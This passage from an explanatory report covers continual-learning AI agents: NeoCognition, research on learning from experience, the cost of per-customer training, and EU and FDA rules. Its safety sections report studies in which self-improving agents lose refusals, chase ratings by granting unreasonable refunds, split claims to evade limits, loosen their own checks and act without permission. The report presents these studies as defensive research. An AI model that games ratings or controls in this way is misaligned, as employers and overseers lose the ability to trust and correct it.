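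In the main experiment, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in sequence. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning the earlier skills declined rapidly. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and depended on the model's ability to learn from examples in its context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. Some forgetting remained, and the model picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

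The method suits an office better than reinforcement learning in one respect, because it needs only a good example, not a reward. A clerk who corrects an agent's claim provides such an example. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method only on expert examples, and leave learning from flawed examples or ordinary conversations to future work.

### Three papers and their links to NeoCognition

Three papers by people connected to the company study how agents can learn from their own actions. All three are mainly Meta's work, and none lists NeoCognition as an affiliation.

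| Paper | Su's role | Kai Zhang's role | Zhang's affiliation on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Learning via Early Experience* | Joint last author, for Ohio State | First author | Meta and Ohio State |
| *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* | None | Third author | Meta |
| *Paying Less Generalization Tax* | None | Fourth author | Meta and Ohio State, with the work done at Meta |

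Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, the other founders, wrote none of them. Zhang was a doctoral student of Su's and worked on WebDreamer. The account "drogozhang" on NeoCognition's Hugging Face page has claimed the second and third papers as its own, as well as *QUEST*. That links Zhang to the company's page but doesn't establish what job, if any, Zhang has at the company. Zhang's personal website doesn't mention NeoCognition, though its latest news dates from January 2025. The papers show what people close to NeoCognition know how to do, but they can't be counted as the company's results.

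### Learning from consequences without rewards

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that agents often get little feedback on their actions. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. Developers therefore often train agents to imitate experts, but this training doesn't show an agent what happens when it acts differently from the expert.

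The researchers took recorded expert tasks and had the agent propose other actions at each step. They carried those actions out and saved the results, such as an error message or a different page. They then used the results in two ways:

- **Predicting the result.** The model learns to predict what each action leads to, and afterwards trains on the expert's actions. This gives it an implicit world model, with no separate simulator.
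- **Explaining the expert's choice.** The model compares the results and writes down why the expert's action was better, then trains on the explanation and the action together. For a shopper with a $20 limit, it might write that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but too expensive, while a $15 blue one meets the limit.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. SearchQA is scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

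| Environment | Before training | Imitation only | With prediction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated laboratory) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trips with constraints) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
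| SearchQA (questions needing search) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (simulated shop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (copies of websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments, and with two other models as well. Explanations helped most where a plan had to satisfy several conditions. In WebShop, the agent needed only an eighth of the expert recordings to outperform imitation with the full set. When the model explained the expert's actions without comparing real outcomes, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%.

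Of the founders' published work, this comes closest to learning on the job. An agent that tried submitting a $600 claim without approval would learn from the 14-day hold even if nobody marked its action as wrong. But the method needs expert recordings to start from and, like SkillWeaver, a safe place to practise. Someone also has to return the software to the same point before each new attempt. Zhang and colleagues trained for each environment separately and didn't test whether an agent could learn them one after another without forgetting earlier ones. The success rate on copies of real websites was still below 10%.

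### Practice in a simulated environment

If trying things in the real software is too slow or risky, the agent can practise in an imitation of it. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, DreamGym. Dawn Song, another of NeoCognition's listed angel investors and advisors, is a co-author.

In DreamGym, a language model trained on recorded interactions simulates the environment. When the agent acts, the model looks up similar past cases, reasons about what would happen, and writes a description of the next screen. At the end of a task, it decides whether the agent succeeded. DreamGym uses these predictions before a task, to train the agent's weights, whereas WebDreamer uses predictions during a task to choose an action.

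DreamGym also invents new tasks, based on those the agent completes only some of the time. It rates each task by the variance of the rewards:

value of a task = success rate × (1 − success rate)

The value peaks at a success rate of 50% and is zero for tasks the agent always or never completes, which give GRPO no training signal.

Chen and colleagues tested the system in three environments. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO.

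| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Simulated practice almost matched real practice in the first two environments, and combining it with a little real practice beat both. The zero in the second row counts only the agent's own steps, since the simulator had learned from recordings of the real environment. A simulator that had learned from 10,000 recorded steps could train an agent to succeed more than half the time in WebShop.

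The WebArena result is weaker than the paper suggests. One passage gives success rates above 30%, but the paper's table shows 9% to 15% for all the DreamGym agents. The abstract's claimed improvement of "over 30%" makes sense only as a relative gain over a very low starting point.

Skills carried over well between the shop and the other websites, but far less well from websites to the simulated household. An office simulator that lacked the undocumented $500 limit would approve the $600 claim and train the agent to submit it. Simulated practice could teach an agent how a program generally behaves before the agent starts work, but it would have to learn a particular finance department's habits from that department.

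### What training in one domain costs in others

To measure how much specializing in one environment hurts performance in others, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in the rest. They used three of the environments above and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The bold figures are for the environment in which the model trained.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
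|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Every score outside the training environment fell by between 7% and 44% of its starting value. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, as *RL's Razor* found, but it still caused a lot of forgetting here.

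The size of the loss depended on the training environment. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed other skills less than training in the realistic household environment. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better in environments that give the agent more information to sort through and require longer plans. They acknowledge that four environments can't settle the matter, so they tested part of the idea directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as a monitor in a kitchen showing a shopping page. When they added such details to WebShop training, the model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld instead of 17.0%, and it learned WebShop almost as well. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped it keep its other skills.

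An initial round of supervised training on three of the environments helped protect the model's WebShop score but not its Sokoban score, and Sokoban wasn't part of that round. The researchers compared this starting model with one that had skipped the round. After training in Sokoban, the starting model lost 11% of its WebShop score, while the other lost 56%. After training in WebShop, the starting model lost 36% of its Sokoban score, while the other's was almost unchanged.

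An employer may not care if a payroll agent gets worse at box puzzles, but it would care if the agent got worse at reading emails about payroll. A company that trains specialist agents therefore has to test the related skills the job needs as well as the one it is teaching.

### Where should an agent's learning go?

Engram, a start-up founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, wants to store a team's knowledge in a model's weights. Lin led the study of sparse memory. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders describe using mostly adapters to train a separate model for each team on its documents and conversations with agents. They compare the result to an employee who has been at the company for years. Engram works with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey.

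They mainly argue that rereading notes for every task is inefficient and produces shallow understanding. Biderman, a founder describing the company's own product, said a trained model could answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000. Lin added that a model must absorb some facts before it can combine them into more complex ideas.

In their self-distillation study, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of the questions with every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% when it was given the correct article instead. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid that year, the figures were 98%, 80% and 100%. Self-distillation therefore did almost as well as perfect retrieval. Retrieval in a real office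 is far from perfect, which leaves room for Engram's approach.

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent first store new lessons in a separate long-term memory, where it can use them at once by reading them into its context. At longer intervals, when it has no outside tasks, the agent would replay what it had stored and train the general lessons into its weights. The researchers borrow the idea from the brain, where the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs patterns slowly. They object to frequent weight updates because these can make the model forget what it learned earlier. They also object to relying on external memory alone, because the store grows without limit or loses important details as the agent compresses it. The position paper presents a design but no experiment showing that the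 whole system works.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Engram's founders expect models to keep using notes and tools, and Biderman admits that facts that change often are hard to train into weights. They disagree mainly about how much to train in, and how soon. Sutton is more optimistic about changing the weights, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

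Su believes an agent needs both kinds of learning but asked his audience how to combine them. In the expense agent's case, the $500 limit probably belongs in a note, because finance may change it next month. The habit of checking for hidden limits before submitting a claim is a better candidate for the weights, because it would be useful for years and at other companies. A person or program has to tell these kinds of lessons apart, decide when a lesson has proved stable, and remove the old note if it contradicts the new training. Neither Su nor his company has published a method for doing this.

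### Training a model for every customer

Storing a separate full model for each customer would be wasteful. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. An adapter 1% of that size takes up 160 megabytes, and many customers can share the same underlying model. For the payroll vendor with 2,000 employers, adapters would cut storage from 32 terabytes to about 0.3.

The training would cost more than the storage. If one update took $50 of computing and each employer's agent had one a week, the vendor would spend $5.2 million a year, before testing any of the results. On Biderman's figures, each question would use 99,900 fewer tokens, which saves about 10 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. An employer would have to ask about 500 such questions a week to cover the update, which a large hospital might do but a small building firm wouldn't.

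Adapters also require access to the weights. Biderman said Engram finds it easiest to work with open models and would need a partnership to adapt a closed one. So a customer may have to choose between the strongest general model and a weaker one adapted to the company.

Separate adapters keep one employer's data away from another's, but they don't solve privacy within a company. A company can block most employees' agents from opening a note about salaries. If someone then trains a shared team model on that note, the block doesn't cover the model, and anyone who uses it might be able to extract the information. The information is also difficult to delete later, and the safest way is to discard the adapter and train a new one without the note.

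Feedback is also scarce. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained in real environments took 80,000 steps, or roughly 8,000 attempts at about ten steps each. An employer with 50 expense claims a month would need more than 13 years to supply that many. The 5,000 steps that followed simulated practice equal about 500 attempts, or ten months of claims. Even then, GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, and each real claim would give the agent only one. Lin pointed out that much office work also has no clear right answer. For example, a manager may accept a report without comment because they liked it or because they didn't read it.

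Finally, an adapter fits one particular set of weights. In the LoRA formula, B × A is a correction to the original weights, and it has no reliable meaning when a new model replaces them. The company then has to retrain and retest every customer's adapter. Retraining requires the original documents and corrections, so the company can't delete them after the first training. A new model can read old notes immediately, which favours keeping a company's knowledge outside the weights for as long as better base models keep arriving every few months.

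### Sending private lessons back to a general model

Su wants specialized agents to pass their lessons back to a general model because, he told his audience, developers have exhausted the public training data. Some lessons would apply at many employers. If agents at 2,000 employers all discover that a payroll program silently drops a leading zero from account numbers, the agents' vendor could teach that to every agent at once. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that practice in many environments would help a model keep its skills, since initial training protected the model's skills in the environments it covered.

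Other lessons conflict from one workplace to another. If one employer holds claims above $500 and another holds those above $750, a general model that learned the average, $625, would be wrong at both. It would have to learn that such limits exist and vary, and leave the exact figure to be learned at each workplace. Engram's founders think this is a reason to give everyone a separate model. Lin said much of what people want models to learn is either private or contradicts what others want.

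Customers would also need a reason to agree. In the same talk, Su said he wanted every company to use what its people and agents learn together to build its own "moats", or advantages that competitors can't easily copy. A company that sent those lessons to a shared model would be helping its competitors copy them. It might still share what its agents learn about a vendor's software in return for a lower price, while keeping its own rules private. Removing names and account numbers wouldn't be enough to protect those rules, because a rule such as "refuse refunds to this type of customer" can be a trade secret without identifying anyone.

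## Safety and regulation of agents that keep learning

NeoCognition said in its launch announcement that understanding their environments more deeply makes its agents "more responsible and safer actors" where the stakes are high. It published no test of this claim.

Su starts from the weakness of fixed rules, which cover only the situations their writers thought of, while a workplace keeps producing others. Suppose a firm forbids its payroll agent from paying anyone more than $20,000 a month. The rule would stop a misplaced decimal point, but not a $4,000 payment to someone who left in March. A competent clerk would see that the payment was abnormal and ask before sending it. Su expects an agent with enough experience of the firm to do the same.

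Noticing the payment takes knowledge of what is normal at that firm, which a general model lacks on its first day. Deciding whether to ask also takes a judgment about costs. An agent should stop and ask when:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

If a wrong payment costs $400 to fix and a question takes $10 of a manager's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. Experience can improve its estimate of that chance, but a manager who rates the agent poorly for interrupting also teaches it to avoid asking. Knowledge of a workplace can also help an agent get around controls. The expense agent, for example, could split a $600 claim to stay below the hidden limit.

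Research from Su's university group gives the argument some indirect support. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Su and Dawn Song, looked for harm that computer-use agents do when given harmless instructions. They had a language model make small, realistic changes to ordinary computer tasks, ran the agent, and revised the wording based on what it did. In one task, a user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent turns on password logins for the entire machine, which makes it easier to break into.

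Claude 4.5 Haiku did something harmful in up to 72.5% of the scenarios involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also excluded simple slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and focused on cases where the agent misread what the user wanted. An agent that knew the firm's security practices would have less to guess, so experience might prevent some of these failures, but the study didn't test an agent that learns.

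### How a tested agent becomes a different one

A developer tests one version of an agent before release. If the agent learns, its users have that version only on the first day. Suppose the payroll vendor with 2,000 employers lets each employer's agent update itself every working day. That produces about 500,000 versions a year, too many to examine closely. If each update had a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed fault, an agent would have about a 71% chance of picking up at least one in 250 working days.

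*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes several kinds of drift. Updates can shift an agent's priorities. For example, a research agent may come to prefer publishable findings to repeating experiments. Updates can also weaken a safeguard while improving the agent's performance on its tasks. If the standard for accepting updates changes, or is biased from the start, the agent keeps the wrong changes.

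In an office, the causes could be ordinary. A manager might approve a report without reading it, and the agent would record its method as a success. Clerks might share a supervisor's login to clear a year-end backlog, and an agent that learns from their records could copy the habit. An agent scored on how many claims it closes may learn that rejecting doubtful claims is quicker than investigating them.

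Agents can draw bad lessons even from accurate feedback. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two memory methods on web tasks at Salesforce and told the agent truthfully whether each attempt had succeeded. In the usual task order, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance, but it lowered the rate by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The usual order happened to start with easy tasks, and a real employer wouldn't arrange work that way.

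The agent often wrote notes that recommended using programming interfaces, although it could only use a browser. Clearer descriptions of the environment and more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the lost performance. Repeated runs with the same setup varied more in 17 of 24 comparisons when the agent had a memory. Two branches of a firm that started with the same agent could therefore end up with agents of different quality.

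### Experiments on safety after learning

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its model, accumulating memories, adding tools and rearranging its workflow. It finds new risks in all four.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

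The researchers also gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including how users had rated each response. The models then faced a new case in which the best-rated kind of response was wrong. They made the unsafe choice 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the records. In one case, the agent advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment shows that past ratings can mislead a model, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in actual use.

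In a longer simulation where the history developed by itself, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety suddenly collapsed. An employer that checked the agent once a month could miss such a change for weeks.

Safety declined gradually when the model retrained itself. In the workflow experiment, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after an optimizer added a step that combined three draft answers. The step favoured the most detailed draft, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

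Simple fixes helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of unsafe choices in the ratings experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. The table shows how often four of the seven models carried out those requests.

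| Model | Web tasks, before learning | Web tasks, after | Household tasks, before learning | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

All seven models became less safe on all three of the study's tests. In a separate comparison on web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with its stored experience in context and 38% with other text of the same length, so the extra text wasn't the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the experience, which mostly showed how to complete tasks and included little about when to stop. That is a problem for Su's argument, because an agent learning from successful payrolls would also see few examples of a clerk rightly refusing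 to pay. Adding past refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to office work, using a simulated personal assistant with 89 linked files of emails, calendars, finances and health records. The agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory procedures or skills. The researchers then switched learning off and gave safety tests to both this agent and an otherwise identical one that had never learned.

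Learning raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The agents that had learned failed 43.9% of the 720 safety tests. The others failed none, partly because the researchers looked for tests that only the learning agent would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts at the test versions tried during that search, the failure rates were 32% with learning and 24% without. This comparison is fairer, though it also comes from a search for failures.

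Changing skills was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked it to. The learning agents' failure rates also varied by model, from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Kimi K2.5.

Learning can also make a model safer if it practises safe behaviour. Gatys and Cheng (2026), in *SIGMA*, had models improve their own behaviour by training on written dilemmas. Although the training used only single-turn chats, harmfulness on one test of agents fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and misconduct on another fell from 79.1 to 3.8. This suggests that NeoCognition should teach its agents to refuse well and ask questions at the right time, instead of expecting safety to follow from knowledge of the workplace.

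### False and harmful memories

An agent that reads emails, web pages and shared files may save a false statement as a fact. Weeks later, the source is gone, and the agent finds only its own note. A filter that examines the current request won't help, because that request is harmless.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how long such damage lasts in 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all running on the same language model. Each agent went through 18 tasks, half malicious and half harmless, while it built a library of skills. The researchers then erased everything except the library and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the new session.

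Their defence checks each skill twice. When the agent writes a skill, a separate model looks for unsafe parts, and the software can delete or narrow them but can't add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the software ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk and retires those that have repeatedly led to harm. In tests on one agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks there. A second version, which tries out repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them, cut harm by 16 points and reduced usefulness by at most 1.3 points.

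An employer can add simpler protections. The agent can record the source of every lesson, and the software can stop text from outside the firm from creating rules about payments or permissions. If a supplier emailed to say its bank account had changed, the agent might note the claim, but an employee would have to confirm it through a known contact.

A guardrail can also check each action just before it happens, wherever the lesson behind it came from. Researchers at Ohio State and Amazon, not including Su, built one called DeAction. It quickly approves steps that the task obviously needs and examines the rest more closely (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *When Actions Go Off-Task*). In the closer check, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, predicts the action's outcome and compares that outcome with the user's request. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction sends the agent a description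 of the problem, and the agent can try again.

On 2,264 human-labelled actions, the best version of the guardrail detected 77% of those that departed from the user's intent, and 90% of its alarms were correct. In live tests, it cut successful attacks by more than 90% without reducing success on ordinary tasks. However, the guardrail has to check actions against what the user wants, and determining that at a particular firm may require the same unwritten knowledge the agent is still learning.

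Das and colleagues tried monitoring the agent's written reasoning instead. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of harmful responses that involved skills, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the fault was in the program the agent was running.

### Controls on learning

To govern a learning agent, an employer needs a log of what the agent has learned, tests before an update takes effect, a way to undo updates, and limits on what the agent may do. Most of these are easier to provide when the lessons are stored outside the model.

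| Control | Notes and skills outside the model | Lessons in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log | People can read each lesson, with its date and source | A developer can log the training data but can't read the resulting lesson |
| Test before an update | Testers can compare the agent with and without one entry | Testers have to recheck many abilities, since training may have changed any of them |
| Rollback | Staff can remove or restore one entry | The developer usually restores an earlier model or adapter and loses later lessons too |
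| Permission limits | Other software can enforce them | Other software can enforce them in the same way |

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also describes individual lessons as much harder to trace or delete once they are in the weights. Even with readable notes, a reviewer can't always tell how strongly a sentence will affect later decisions.

Some coding products already have controls on what their agents learn. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval before it uses automatically extracted memories or skills. Claude Code keeps project memories in files that people can inspect and edit. GitHub Copilot checks remembered facts about a project before relying on them and drops those that go unused. Prime Agent offers an update history with rollback.

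An agent that passes a safety test can later become unsafe if its workplace changes, even if the agent doesn't. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make permission-checking programs more efficient. Some of the resulting programs saved the answer to a permission check and reused it until a local version number changed. These programs passed every test, so the researchers added a condition in which someone could withdraw permission elsewhere without changing that number. Under this condition, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission, while the original, slower programs still worked correctly.

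In a longer experiment with 48 histories, software that chose programs by their old test scores kept an unsafe program in 22 cases, although a correct alternative was stored each time. When the researchers reran the tests and updated the scores, the software chose a correct program in all 48 histories. Three of those programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, so the original tests had gaps. An employer should therefore retest a payroll agent whenever finance changes a rule or the agent learns something.

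Rejecting a bad update doesn't make an agent safe if the version already running is also faulty. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing the agent if none does. In their main experiment, this approach ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

A self-learning agent can adopt harmful updates if the evaluator that judges them is too optimistic. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which a naive procedure with a strongly optimistic evaluator adopted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. A stricter procedure adopted no harmful updates, but it missed some useful ones when samples were smaller.

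*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robots, points out that testing before release can stop a bad version before anyone uses it, whereas automatic rollback has to wait for performance to drop. In payroll, some people would already have received the wrong pay by then. Rollback can't recall money that has left the account, so an agent should need stricter approval for actions that nobody can reverse.

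Rollback may also be incomplete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. A language model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the description was back to normal:

share of the change that remained = (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 68%

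The experiment used one small model and five tasks, so the exact figure means little. But it shows how a false rule can survive in the memories an agent formed while following it. An employer that deletes such a rule should also review what the agent saved while the rule was in force.

Permission limits protect an employer even when all other controls fail. If an agent can prepare a payroll but can't send it, a person has to release the money, whatever the agent has learned. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping permission limits, logs and evaluators outside the parts of the system the agent can change. Otherwise an agent looking for a faster way to finish its work might loosen a check that slows it down.

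### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or assign work based on their behaviour or personal traits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products can also be high-risk.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Other parts of the Act already apply.

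Two provisions deal directly with high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The customer service agent that learned from its own well-rated refund is an example of such a feedback loop. Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, protection against tampering with training data.

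Article 43 requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

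A payroll agent that applies fixed pay rates probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that also assigns shifts based on employees' past behaviour normally would be. From December 2027, the vendor of such an agent would need to assess it, log its operation, provide for human oversight and monitor it after release.

The vendor could say in advance that the agent may learn each employer's opening hours, qualification rules and busy periods. It could also set limits on performance and require every update to pass a fixed set of tests for errors and discrimination. Learning that a hospital needs two more nurses on Friday nights would fit this plan. If the agent learned to give unpopular shifts to people who rarely complain, the vendor would have to undo the change or possibly reassess the system, because the plan doesn't cover it.

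This is awkward for NeoCognition because the exemption covers changes the provider foresaw, while much of the product's appeal is that it would learn things nobody thought to write down. A plan can describe kinds of lessons instead of listing each one, but the Act doesn't say exactly how broad those kinds may be. An ordinary payroll agent could also begin to judge employees without anyone deciding that it should. Under the Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk. It is less clear how this applies when the change came from the agent's own learning.

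### Advance plans for medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable arrangement for medical devices, including software. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

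In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, the FDA asks that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should be specific enough to verify and keep the device within its intended use. A plan can cover automatic updates and let a device adapt differently at different hospitals.

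A hospital's payroll agent wouldn't need such a plan, because US law excludes purely administrative software from the definition of a medical device. An agent that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue would normally count as one. Its manufacturer might propose that the agent adjust to each hospital's scanners once a month. Each updated version would have to find at least 95% of the urgent cases in a fixed set of 1,000 scans without raising too many false alarms, and the hospital would keep the previous version if the new one failed.

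If the FDA approved that plan, the agent could learn that one scanner produces darker images than another. It couldn't start recommending treatment, even if doctors responded well to its suggestions, because that would change its intended use. The manufacturer would also need to control what the agent wrote in its notes, since a note that changed which patients came first could affect safety as much as a change to its weights.
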